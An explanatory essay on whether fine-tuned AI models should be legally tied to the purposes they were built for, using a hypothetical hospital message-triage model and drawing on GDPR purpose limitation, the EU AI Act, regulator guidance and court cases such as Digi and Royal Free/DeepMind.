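# Should fine-tuned models be bound to the deployment purposes they were built for?

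## Fine-tuned models, their purposes and what binding would mean

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further, on a smaller body of data, to suit it to a particular task or setting. Developers usually start with a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks, and produce a narrower tool, such as one that sorts a hospital's messages or flags explicit images on a website. They normally test the tool for that job. But the finished model is a computer file, and anyone who has the file can use it for another job at almost no cost. One proposal would bind the model by law to the purpose its developers built it for. A milder one would allow other uses, provided that someone tests the model again in the new setting.

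### How fine-tuning works, and why models travel

A language model consists mainly of weights, often billions of numbers, that determine what text it produces in response to its input. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, a developer runs enormous quantities of text through the model and adjusts the weights step by step until it predicts that text well. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on different material, such as a few thousand doctors' notes, each paired with the summary a doctor would want.

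Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that original training and fine-tuning rely on the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects. In the three families of models they plotted, fine-tuning used less than a tenth of the computing power of the original training. Fine-tuning can considerably improve performance on a narrow task, but it usually adjusts general abilities the model already had. A model fine-tuned for one job is therefore likely to keep many abilities unrelated to that job.

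A copy of a model's weights on another computer gives the same results for the same input (leaving aside the randomness that many systems add on purpose), and nothing in the weights restricts them to the job the developers tested. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells access can at least watch how customers use the model, but once the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies.

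Much of the copying happens through Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models there. One IBM model in the 2025 data had 146 descendants, in a tree five generations deep. Fine-tuning on worked examples is the most common way to make one model from another, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads to models made that way.

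When models are fine-tuned from other models, the documentation carries over less reliably than the weights. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues studied had no model card, the document meant to describe a model's uses and risks, and cards tended to get shorter from parent to offspring. Licences tended to become more permissive, sometimes departing from the upstream terms. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, audited a set of open models on Hugging Face and found several whose stated parent may be wrong. Any plan to keep a statement of purpose attached to a model has to address these gaps and errors.

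### A hospital model and three moves

A hypothetical hospital in the European Union receives more messages through its secure patient website than its nurses can read promptly. It downloads a general-purpose language model and fine-tunes it on several years of its own patients' messages, each labelled with the level of urgency a nurse gave it. After testing the model on messages held back from training, the hospital uses it to assign an urgency level to every new message. Nurses read all the messages, starting with the most urgent, so a message the model misjudges may be read late but will still be read. The fine-tuned model will still write prose if given different instructions.

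Real models come close to this. In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026), Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues fine-tuned language models to decide which of two patient messages a clinician should attend to first, and used the answers to sort a whole inbox. Their two fine-tuned models with 8 billion weights beat unmodified models of that size by 15 and 16 points on measures of sorting, and one of them also beat a general model with 120 billion weights. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) tested models on artificial messages. A small fine-tuned model scored 0.81 for judging urgency, while a general model given only instructions scored 0.295, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. These results give the hospital good reason to fine-tune.

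In Move A, a second hospital takes a copy of the model and uses it for the same task, sorting messages for its own nurses. In Move B, the first hospital has the model answer patients with no nurse in between. In Move C, an employer obtains a copy and uses it to infer its workers' mental health from their messages.

Move C is more plausible than it may sound, because a tool that ranks patient messages has to detect signs of psychiatric crisis. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) had physicians label 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Their list of hazards included behavioural health.

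### Four kinds of change

When a model moves to a new deployment, any of four things can change without the others: its weights, the instructions and tools around it, the people who use it or are affected by its output, and the consequences of that output.

| | Weights | Instructions or tools | Users and affected people | Consequences of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A: another hospital | Same | Same | New nurses, new patients | Much the same: the order in which nurses read |
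| Move B: answering patients | Same | New: write a reply | Patients read the output themselves | A patient may act on a wrong answer |
| Move C: screening workers | Same | New: look for signs of mental illness | An employer reads, workers bear the effects | Promotion, discipline, dismissal |

The weights stay the same in every row, although in practice the hospital might well fine-tune the model again before attempting Move B. A rule that applied only when someone changed the weights would not cover any of the three moves.

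Ritch's method measures the distance between two models from their weights alone. Unrelated models score near 1.57, the top of the scale. A hundred steps of fine-tuning moved a small model by 0.0176, while compressing one into a coarser number format, a common way to save memory, moved it by 0.258. An exact copy scores zero, apart from rounding error, whether it sorts mail for nurses or screens staff for an employer.

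California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined derivative models more broadly. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the definition included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software, as well as fine-tuned ones. It still covered only what had happened to the software, not the people involved or the stakes.

New instructions alone can change a model's test result. *SAGE* (2025) gives the example of a model that can produce different results on a self-harm test in its standard form and when set up as a cooking assistant. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examines how safety scores depend on the test's format and the software wrapped around the model. It suggests that a bare question with a fixed answer format is itself a setting, and that if developers train a model to behave safely in that setting, its behaviour may be fitted to it. This remains a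 hypothesis because the authors could not see the models' training data.

Move A changes the clinicians and patients involved, so it is less harmless than it looks. Gatto and colleagues note that clinicians disagree about what counts as "urgent" according to their specialty, their experience and whether they practise in the city or the country. A model trained on one hospital's labels therefore learns that hospital's way of judging urgency. In the study by Basu and colleagues, Medicaid patients' messages had a lower reading level than scenarios scripted by physicians, and 59.1% of them contained colloquialisms, against 19.5% of the scripted ones. The scripted set had only 41 cases, so the size of that gap is rough, but it supports their warning that safety shown at academic medical centres cannot be assumed to hold elsewhere. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues more generally that most safety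 tests use isolated prompts, whereas safety in use depends on who is using the system and for what.

In an example from the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), a robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the house of someone who needs assistance.

Move B raises the stakes because it removes the nurse who would have caught the mistake. Basu and colleagues required a tool for triage without a clinician to catch at least 80% of hazardous messages and correctly pass at least 80% of harmless ones. Nothing they tried met both requirements, including set-ups built on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best balanced single tool managed about 59% on each. With clinicians reviewing whatever the software flagged, one arrangement caught 94% of the hazards, but it flagged 878 of every 1,000 messages, so the clinicians were reading nearly everything.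 Newer models may do better. Still, much of the safety in that arrangement came from the clinicians, and someone who copies the weights does not get the clinicians too.

### Two reasons for binding

The idea of tying a model to its purpose comes from data protection law. Under the purpose limitation rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must specify why it is collecting personal data and may not then process them in a way incompatible with that purpose. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) describes the rule's aim as reducing the risks of processing by limiting what anyone may do with the data. Exceptions include consent and scientific research, and the GDPR lists five factors for judging whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. The rule covers only personal data, but some scholars want a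 version of it for models.

*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) argues for such a version with a hypothetical case close to Move C. Researchers at a university hospital train a model on recordings of volunteer patients to predict depression or anxiety from a person's voice. An insurance company acquires the model and applies it to people who phone the company. Applicants may refuse the analysis, but then their application fails.

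In this story, the harm occurs because the model works. A company can use it to learn things that people would not have disclosed, and those harmed need not have been patients or contributed to the training data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier treat this as a problem of power, because whoever holds a trained model can use it on anyone, for any purpose, unless the public has some control over its reuse. They want to bind models to their purposes to prevent people from abusing what the models can do.

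The other reason is that evidence from a test supports conclusions only about conditions like those in which the model was tested. The second hospital in Move A wants exactly what the first one wanted and is not abusing the model, but it does not yet have good grounds for believing that the model will work on its own patients.

These reasons call for different rules. Suppose the employer in Move C tests the model on its own workforce and finds that it detects depression very accurately. That settles the worry about evidence but leaves workers more exposed to abuse, because the employer will now trust the model's results. In Move A, by contrast, a ban on new purposes would not protect the second hospital's patients, because the purpose has not changed.

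A good evaluation might consider harm to the workers as well as accuracy, and stop Move C because of that harm. But an evaluator who rejects a use because the model would succeed at it is judging the purpose, and can't settle that judgement with a test score.

### Three strengths of binding

The heaviest form of binding is a ban on incompatible uses, which would make Move C unlawful however well the model performed. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's own definition is stricter still. It would allow people to train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected, which on its face rules out even closely related uses.

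One objection is that a ban would stop good uses along with bad ones. If the hospital's model turned out to be good at spotting the side effects of drugs, a strict reading of the ban could keep everyone from using it for that. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier answer that purpose limitation would promote research because it guards against abuse of the results. They add that the public can fully endorse a beneficial project only if the model stays with its original purpose. That seems plausible for psychiatric patients who volunteer their recordings, but it is harder to see what purpose limitation offers a firm that has fine-tuned a model on its own sales records.

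A middle course is to allow any of the moves once someone has tested the model for its new deployment context, meaning the task, users, affected people, language, tools and consequences involved in its use. This suits Moves A and B, which lack evidence, but testing costs money. Basu and colleagues had three physicians independently judge each of their 2,000 messages, and a small clinic that wants to borrow a model could hardly do the same. If every change required a study on that scale, some clinics would go without a useful tool, and others would probably skip the study without telling anyone.

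The lightest option is no binding beyond liability for harm. Anyone may move a model anywhere, but pays damages if the move injures somebody. This puts the least burden on the many moves that injure nobody, and it gives people a reason to test. But it depends on the victim finding out. A patient who followed bad advice in Move B has the message to show to a court, but a worker passed over for promotion in Move C may never learn that a model read her emails. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe how an insurer could build the psychiatric model into a larger one for assessing risk, so that the prediction of illness shapes the decision without appearing as an output or going into a file.

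A legislature could combine the three by banning a short list of uses like Move C, requiring testing before moves like A and B, and imposing liability for everything else. Any scheme that includes the ban has to settle what the hospital's model was built for.

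## Stating what a model is for

A stated purpose can limit a model only if someone other than its author can tell whether a proposed use fits it. If the hospital wrote that its model existed "to improve patient care", almost any use would fit. If it named the software version, the next update would put the model outside its stated purpose. European law has one set of rules for stating a purpose for personal data and another for AI systems, and the hospital has to follow both.

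### What data protection law asks for

The GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate" purposes. Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation explains those words in detail. The Article 29 Working Party, in which the EU's national data protection authorities then met, issued it in 2013. The opinion interprets the 1995 directive that the GDPR later replaced, but the GDPR kept the three adjectives.

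A specified purpose is detailed enough to show which processing it covers, and the organisation must settle it by the time it collects the data. The Working Party gave four examples that are usually too vague on their own: "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research". A hospital can't tell from "future research", for example, whether it needs its patients' dates of birth. The detail matters because an organisation uses the purpose to work out which data it needs, how long to keep them and what safeguards to apply, and a regulator uses it to judge whether the organisation obeyed the law.

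How much detail a stated purpose needs depends on the setting. In the Working Party's examples, a boutique that posts a paper catalogue to 200 customers can simply say that it does so. A large online retailer that uses complex analytics to choose offers for each customer must explain far more, including the criteria it uses to profile people. A model that ranks patients by urgency is closer to the retailer's case.

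The Working Party warned that a detailed statement of purpose can be counterproductive if it is legalistic and full of disclaimers. It described a bank whose general terms listed several purposes: providing the services a client requested, telling clients about other services, preventing fraud and meeting legal duties. Most clients would understand the first, but the others were too general to serve as a specification. The Working Party doubted that listing them gave the bank any more freedom to reuse the data.

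A purpose is explicit when the organisation states it so clearly that its staff, its contractors, the regulator and the people in the data all understand it the same way. The hospital should therefore be careful with the word "triage". A nurse may take it to mean putting messages in order, while a software supplier may take it to mean deciding which messages no nurse needs to read.

A legitimate purpose complies with the law in the broadest sense, including employment, consumer and discrimination law. The employer in Move C could write a very precise purpose, such as "to identify workers with depression from their messages before deciding promotions". That purpose would be specified and, if the employer told its workers, explicit. It would still have to comply with employment and discrimination law, and its precision would mainly make it easier to refuse.

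### Models whose uses nobody knows yet

Regulators have had to adapt these requirements to models that can do many things. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, starts from whether the developer already knows how people will use the system. It presented this distinction in slides in June 2024 (CNIL, 2024) and keeps it in *AI system development*, an overview of its recommendations.

When an organisation knows how it will use a system, the purpose of developing the system follows from the purpose of using it. The CNIL gives the example of an organisation that collects photographs of passengers on trains to train an algorithm that measures how crowded the trains are. If measuring crowds is a specified, explicit and legitimate purpose, so is building the dataset for it. The organisation must still check development and use separately, for instance for their legal basis and how long it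 keeps the data. The hospital is in this position because it knew before fine-tuning the model that nurses would use it to sort messages.

When a developer does not yet know how a model will be used, the CNIL requires it to state the type of system and the capabilities it can reasonably foresee. The CNIL accepts a purpose such as developing a large language model able to answer questions, write letters and reports, translate, summarise, classify text and analyse feelings. It rejects "development of a generative AI model" because this lists no capabilities. It also rejects "development of a model to identify a person's age" because this leaves out the type of model. Yet the public would learn more from that description about how the model might affect them than from many descriptions of a language model.

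This is a workable way to inform people whose data go into a general-purpose model, but it hardly limits how the model is used. A model that can answer questions, classify text and analyse feelings can sort messages for nurses, reply to patients and screen workers, so all three uses fit the wording that the CNIL accepts. Whoever deploys the model has to set the limit later. The CNIL allows for this in its guidance by telling developers of general-purpose systems to remind users that they must define the purpose of their own deployment as precisely as possible.

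The UK's regulator, the ICO, separated the stages more sharply. In its *Generative AI second call for evidence* of February 2024, it treated developing a generative model and developing an application based on it as different purposes, whether or not anyone fine-tunes the model in between. Collecting data from the web is another separate purpose. A developer that relies on a purpose as broad as "developing a generative AI model" will struggle to show why it needs particular kinds of personal data. The ICO accepted that purposes are harder to define at early stages, but still expected developers to consider what deployments might result and what the model would be able to do.

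Training requires old messages and the nurses' labels for them, while sorting requires only the message that has just arrived. If one purpose covered both, the hospital could keep every new message indefinitely in case it wanted to retrain.

Bhatti (2024), in *Comments to the ICO on Generative AI*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that the ICO should not apply the principle to general-purpose models, because their uses are unknown by definition. Bhatti wanted the ICO to apply it instead to organisations that fine-tune models for deployment. That would leave people whose data went into the original model with less protection. But Bhatti and the regulators agree that whoever fine-tunes a model for a job, as the hospital does, can say what the job is.

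The ICO's text was a consultation, and the regulator published its response in December 2024, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In January 2026 the ICO published a report on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It warned that organisations are tempted to define their purposes too broadly because such tasks are open-ended. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advises clients to set a specific purpose for each processing activity instead. Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). Later that month the ICO (2026) listed the code and separate guidance on agents among its plans for the following year.

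### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act attaches a purpose to the system instead of the data. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out the definition in Article 3(12), under which the intended purpose is the use the provider intends for the system, including the specific context and conditions of that use. The provider is the party that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service. Its instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation determine what the intended purpose is.

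This definition matters because the Act places heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many tools for hiring and managing workers. The European Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 to help people recognise these systems. It wants providers to describe what their system does and leave no ambiguity about its scope. If they intend it for several contexts, they should describe each one.

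Under the draft, the European Commission would treat a system's intended purpose as including high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

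Suppose the hospital published its model with a card that called it "a versatile tool for understanding how people write about their health" and suggested employers as users. Under this approach, a licence clause against employment decisions would do little to protect the hospital. If every document instead described the model as a tool for sorting patients' messages for nurses, the employer's use would fall outside the intended purpose, and the employer might take on a provider's duties by changing that purpose.

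Having a person check the output does not change the purpose either, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) points out in its analysis of the draft. A tool for ranking job applicants is still one when a manager reviews the ranking. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the provider must assess the intended use before putting the system on the market or into service, and that a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

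The draft gives providers a stronger reason to state a narrow purpose than data protection law does. A vague purpose gives an organisation that holds personal data more freedom in how it uses the data, at least until a regulator objects, whereas a provider that describes an AI system vaguely may bring the heavier duties on itself. The risk is that a provider will state a narrow purpose and quietly expect customers to ignore it, which is presumably why the Commission wants to look at marketing and examples as well as the formal documents.

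The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation was due to end on 23 July 2026, with a final version planned for the end of that year, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. No final version had been found by early December. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline last updated in October 2026, lists 2 December 2027 as the date when the duties for high-risk uses such as employment start to apply.

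### Too broad and too narrow

The easier mistake is to write too broadly. If the hospital stated that its model would "support communication with patients", Move B would fit, since answering patients is communication. "Analysing language to promote health and wellbeing" would allow Move C as well, because the employer could call its screening a wellbeing programme. The hospital can catch this mistake by thinking of a similar use it would not want and checking that the wording excludes it.

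A stated purpose can also become too broad when it groups several operations together. The Article 29 Working Party allowed an organisation to state an overall purpose and group related operations under it. Handling a claim for a social benefit, for example, includes verifying the claimant's identity and checking eligibility. But it warned against using one broad purpose to justify activities only remotely related to the original aim. The purpose "sorting messages for nurses" covers checking the model for errors but not measuring which nurses read fastest, even though both could use the same log.

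The opposite mistake is to specify details that have to change. If the stated purpose named the weights file, the version of the patient website, the twelve nurses on the rota and a training set ending in December 2025, the hospital would breach it by hiring a thirteenth nurse. Retraining the model after patients began to write about a new drug would also breach it, even though that would make the model safer for the same job. Even copying customer data into a test database to fix a fault can raise a question about purpose, as it did in the Digi case before the EU's Court of Justice.

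A hospital with such a statement would either stop making useful updates or stop taking the statement seriously. After a few awkward breaches, its lawyers would probably replace the statement with one that is far too broad.

The solution is to keep two documents. The purpose statement describes the job and the circumstances that make it acceptable, and should rarely change. A separate technical record lists the current weights, training data and test results, and changes with every update. When the hospital retrains the model on newer messages, it has to test again because the old results are for a version it no longer uses, but it doesn't have to decide again what the model is for.

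### A purpose statement for the hospital model

The statement below assumes that the hospital is in France and treats adults. The wording is an illustration and follows no official form.

| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Development | The hospital trains and tests a text classifier on its patients' past messages and the urgency levels nurses gave them, for the task below and no other. |
| Task | The model gives each new message from the hospital's secure patient website one of four urgency levels, so that nurses can read the most urgent first. |
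| Users | Nurses at this hospital who have completed training on the tool and its known errors. |
| Affected people | Patients of this hospital aged 18 or over, and relatives or carers who write for them. |
| Language | French. Messages in other languages go to the top of the queue without an urgency level. |
| Autonomy | The model changes the order of reading and nothing else. It does not reply, close messages or book appointments. A nurse reads every message on the working day it arrives. |
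| Consequences | If the model is wrong, a nurse may read an urgent message several hours late. The website tells patients to phone in an emergency. |
| Excluded uses | Replying to patients; deciding that no nurse need read a message; diagnosis; judging nurses' work; inferring anyone's health for an employer or insurer. |
| Updates within the purpose | Correcting errors, changing servers, and retraining on newer messages of the same kind once the hospital has repeated its tests. |

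An inspector could check most of these lines against records the hospital probably has. Time stamps show whether a nurse read every message the same day, and the outgoing mail log shows whether the model has replied to anyone.

The hospital could accept a certain rate of error because a mistake delays a patient by a few hours. The line on consequences records this reason, but it is easy to leave out because it describes the hospital's routine more than the software.

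The statement names this hospital's nurses and patients, so Move A falls outside the purpose even though the task is identical. If the hospital had written "nurses in French hospitals", Move A to another French hospital would have been within the purpose. Either wording is defensible, but the broader one might suggest that the model had been tested in hospitals where it hadn't. The narrower one still allows the move, but someone has to decide on it before the copy leaves.

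Readers may assume that any use missing from the list of exclusions is allowed. No list could be complete, so the hospital should add a warning that a use must fit the other lines even if the list doesn't exclude it.

Some exclusions can also be built into the design. The CNIL recommends recording functions that a system's design rules out, such as detecting feelings with a classifier whose fixed list of categories doesn't allow for it. The hospital's software could likewise accept only four possible outputs from the model, so that users could not get a written reply. This would not restrict someone who had the weights and wrote different software around them. The CNIL also recommends naming the foreseeable capabilities that carry the most risk. The hospital should record that the model has learned to detect signs of psychiatric crisis, which a later holder might not guess from the words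 "urgency level".

Even a careful statement of purpose counts for less than how people use the model. The Article 29 Working Party held that where a stated purpose does not match reality, the authorities must work out the actual purpose from the facts and from what people could reasonably expect. Suppose the nurses stop opening messages with the lowest urgency level. The weights and the paperwork have not changed, but the model's ratings now determine which patients a nurse hears from. The hospital has excluded that use in writing, so it would have to get the nurses to read those messages again or justify the new use on its own merits.

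## Deciding whether a new use fits the original purpose

The hospital's purpose statement rules out all three moves, so a strict ban would block them all. Data protection law is more flexible because it lets an organisation reuse personal data for a compatible purpose. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for judging compatibility, in what lawyers call the compatibility test. Legislators wrote the test for data, but much of it also works for models.

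### The five factors

The controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data, must apply the test. It first has to establish whether the purpose has changed. Funta and Kohlenz (2026) point out in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that new technology alone doesn't change the purpose. A shop that holds addresses for deliveries can move them to new software and keep the same purpose, as long as it still uses them for deliveries. If it uses the same addresses to train a system that recommends products, it has a new purpose.

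When the purpose is new, the controller must consider, among other things:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one;
- the context in which it collected the data, particularly its relationship with the people concerned;
- the nature of the data, particularly whether they are of a sensitive kind, such as health data or criminal records;
- the possible consequences of the new use for those people;
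- the existence of appropriate safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

The GDPR's preamble adds that the context includes what people could reasonably expect, given their relationship with the controller. The factors have no fixed weights, and a controller may consider others. If the new purpose fits the original one, the controller doesn't need a new legal basis (one of the six grounds, such as consent or a contract, on which the GDPR allows processing).

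### Digi's forgotten database

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained how the factors work in a Hungarian case, *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), usually known as *Digi*. After a server fault in April 2018, Digi, one of Hungary's leading internet and television providers, copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a new test database. It fixed the fault but forgot to delete the copy.

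On 23 September 2019 an "ethical hacker", someone who looks for security holes in order to report them, told Digi that he had accessed the data of about 322,000 people, and sent a line from the test database as proof. Digi closed the hole, deleted the database and reported the breach to Hungary's data protection authority two days later. In May 2020 the authority fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000, for breaching purpose limitation and storage limitation, which forbids keeping identifiable data for longer than the purpose requires. Digi challenged the decision, and the Budapest court referred the case to the CJEU.

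Digi said that the test database was meant to keep subscribers' data accessible until the errors were fixed, which served the same purpose as before, supplying the service in the contract. The authority said that the database's purpose was to run tests and correct errors, which was new. The CJEU identified the purpose from the facts that the Budapest court had set out, which matched the authority's account, so the compatibility test applied.

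According to the CJEU, the five factors reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original purpose and the later use, and keep the later use within customers' legitimate expectations. Digi's testing had such a link, because errors in the subscriber database could disrupt the service that customers had paid for, and customers would expect the company to correct them. Nothing in the case file suggested that the data were sensitive, that the testing itself had harmed anyone or that safeguards were missing, although the Budapest court still had to check. Copying the data for testing could therefore be compatible with the original purpose.

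However, Digi had to erase the copy once the tests were over, because it no longer needed it. The company said it had kept the copy by oversight, but the CJEU held that this was irrelevant.

Halász reports in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* that the Budapest court then annulled the finding on purpose limitation but upheld the one on storage limitation. The authority set a new fine of 80 million forints in June 2023. Halász adds that the court regarded the five factors as examples and thought meeting even one might be enough. That is hard to reconcile with Article 6(4), which requires the controller to take all five into account, as the CJEU had done. If one were enough, the employer in Move C could pass the test by encrypting its workers' messages.

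The judgment supports letting the hospital copy old messages into a test system to correct errors in the sorting tool, as long as the hospital deletes the copies afterwards. It gives less support to building a new tool from the same messages.

### When a purpose counts as new

An organisation with one set of data and one team may argue that it has only one purpose. Bulgarian prosecutors were in that position in the CJEU's *VS v Inspektor v Inspektorata kam Visshia sadeben savet* (2022). They had opened a case in 2013 after an incident in a bar, and a man known in the judgment as VS took part in the case as a victim. In 2018 the prosecutor accused everyone involved in the incident, including VS, who complained that the prosecutors had used data they collected from him as a victim to charge him in the same case.

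The CJEU held that investigating an offence and prosecuting someone for it are separate purposes. Investigators have to gather anything that might be relevant, because they do not yet know what happened, while prosecutors need only what proves the charge. The consequences for the person can also be very different. The purposes would have differed even if VS had not gone from victim to accused. The prosecutors could still use the data if Bulgarian law authorised it and the use was necessary and proportionate.

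The CJEU decided this part of the case under the EU's directive on data in criminal justice, which names investigation and prosecution, so the reasoning doesn't apply directly to a hospital. But the reasoning weakens the argument that sorting messages and answering them must be one purpose because both happen in the same inbox. VS had also sued the state over the length of the proceedings, and the prosecutors produced other files about him in their defence. The CJEU applied the GDPR to that use, because defending against a claim for damages is not fighting crime.

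### Consent, legislation and research

A controller doesn't need to apply the compatibility test if the people concerned consent to the new purpose, or if EU or national law provides for the new use and is a necessary and proportionate way of protecting certain public objectives. In both cases the controller must still tell people about the new purpose and their rights, including any right to object.

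The CJEU's *Norra Stockholm Bygg AB v Per Nycander AB* (2023) shows how much a court must still check when it relies on legislation. A Swedish builder sued its customer for the unpaid balance on an office block it had built. The customer replied that the builder's staff had worked fewer hours than the builder claimed, and asked to see the electronic register of staff attendance on site. Swedish law required the register so that tax inspectors could detect undeclared work.

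Using the register as evidence in a dispute about a bill was a new purpose, and the workers had not consented to it. Sweden's rules on evidence could nevertheless permit it, because they served the proper conduct of court cases. The CJEU required the Swedish court to weigh the workers' interests first. The Swedish court had to consider whether less intrusive evidence, such as testimony from selected witnesses, would be enough, and whether to hide names or restrict what the parties could do with the register. In *Ö 1750-20*, the Swedish Supreme Court ordered the holder of the register to produce it with the identity numbers redacted.

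In June 2026, the CJEU held in *NTH Haustechnik* that the GDPR does not automatically bar evidence that one side may have obtained unlawfully, as E+H's *Obtained in Breach of Data Protection Law* explains. A court that uses such evidence must still follow the GDPR's principles, including limiting the data to what is necessary. An employer might therefore use its unlawful screening as evidence against a worker at a hearing over her dismissal after Move C.

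The GDPR is more lenient about research. It presumes that reuse for scientific or historical research, statistics or archiving in the public interest is compatible with the original purpose, provided that the organisation adopts certain safeguards. A hospital that wanted to study whether its old messages revealed the side effects of a new drug would benefit from this presumption. In this respect, the GDPR is milder than the ban Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose for models. But the presumption covers only the study, so the hospital would need a separate justification if it later used the results to make decisions about individual patients.

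Consent works less well for models than for data. The patients whose messages trained the model can agree to a new use of those messages, but they can't agree on behalf of workers at another organisation. The workers' consent would mean little if refusing counted against them, as it does for the insurance applicants in Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

British regulators dealt with a case much closer to the hospital's. In September 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS trust that runs a London hospital, agreed to let Google's AI company DeepMind process about 1.6 million partial patient records, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*. The records were for Streams, an app for alerting clinicians to acute kidney injury. Most of the patients had never had that condition, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind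 Health received NHS data on inappropriate legal basis, says Dame Caldicott*.

The trust relied on patients' implied consent to "direct care", the idea that people who accept treatment also accept that those treating them will use their records. Fiona Caldicott, who advised the government on the confidentiality of patient data as National Data Guardian, rejected this argument in *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016). The trust had told her that it was not yet using the app and had only tested a prototype on a small scale. Because clinicians had not used the app to care for anyone, direct care could not justify sharing the records.

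In July 2017 the ICO ruled that the trust had broken the law. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), patients would not reasonably have expected the trust to use their information in this way, and the trust should have told them far more. The regulator could impose penalties of up to £500,000 but instead asked the trust to sign an undertaking. The trust had to establish a proper legal basis, explain how it would respect its duty of confidence, complete a privacy assessment and commission an audit. DeepMind (2017) admitted that it had underestimated how complex the health service and the rules on patient data were.

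The ICO applied a 1998 British statute and based its findings on the lack of a legal basis and on unfairness to patients, so it did not rule on the five factors. The case is still useful to compare with Digi's, because both Digi and the Royal Free copied data to test software. Digi's customers had a contract for the service that the testing was meant to repair, and nothing suggested that their data were sensitive. The Royal Free, however, gave an outside company health records to test a new product. In *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, the ICO added that it was not persuaded the trial needed 1.6 million records.

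A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* observes that the main failings would have been the same if the hospital had tested the app by itself, without Google. This complicates the proposal to retest a model whenever it moves to a new setting, because a realistic test in a new hospital requires real messages from that hospital's patients, and using them for a test needs its own justification.

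### Training AI on old data

The CJEU does not appear to have applied the five factors to AI training yet. In a related German case in May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a request from a consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, to stop Meta from training AI on its users' public data. According to Freshfields (2025), a law firm that finds the decision convincing, the court held that Meta could rely on "legitimate interests". This legal basis requires a controller to weigh its own interests against those of the people in the data.

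The court gave weight to users having heard about the plan the year before and being able to object, heise online's *Urgent decision* reports. Some people appeared in other users' posts and could not object, but the court thought they were unlikely to suffer any specific disadvantage, according to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*. Hamburg's data protection regulator disagreed about older posts, arguing at the hearing that the people who wrote them could not have foreseen AI training, as Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025) recounts. The ruling came in urgent proceedings, and the regulator's head, Thomas Fuchs, told Computer Weekly he was quite sure the CJEU would eventually decide the question.

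The Cologne decision does little to support the hospital's case. Meta wanted to train on an enormous number of posts that users had made public, whereas the hospital's training set is a far smaller collection of private messages from people who were ill.

Funta and Kohlenz argue that training a model, validating it and applying it are legally distinct stages, each of which may change the purpose. On that view, the hospital had to apply the compatibility test to its old messages before fine-tuning. The hospital has a reasonable case that the uses are compatible. Patients wrote to get care, and a tool that brings urgent messages to a nurse sooner serves that care, so the link is at least as close as in Digi. But because the messages contain health data, the hospital should have told patients about the plan, used no more messages than it needed and restricted who could see them.

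### Applying the factors to the three moves

One can apply the test to a model by replacing the purpose for which an organisation collected data with the purpose for which it built the model. The law does not require this, and whether the model itself counts as personal data is a separate question. The table gives a plausible result for each move.

| Factor | Move A: another hospital | Move B: answering patients | Move C: screening workers |
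|---|---|---|---|
| Link between purposes | Very close: the same task | Fairly close: the same patients and inbox, but a new task | None, although the model has the necessary ability |
| Context and expectations | Patients would probably accept it if told | Patients expect an answer, but from a nurse | Neither patients nor workers would expect it |
| Nature of the data | Health data | Health data | Health data in training; in use, work messages that may reveal health |
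| Possible consequences | A nurse reads an urgent message late | A patient acts on wrong advice | Discipline or dismissal |
| Safeguards | Nurses read everything the same day, if the new hospital does likewise | No nurse checks the reply | An employer has little reason to adopt any |
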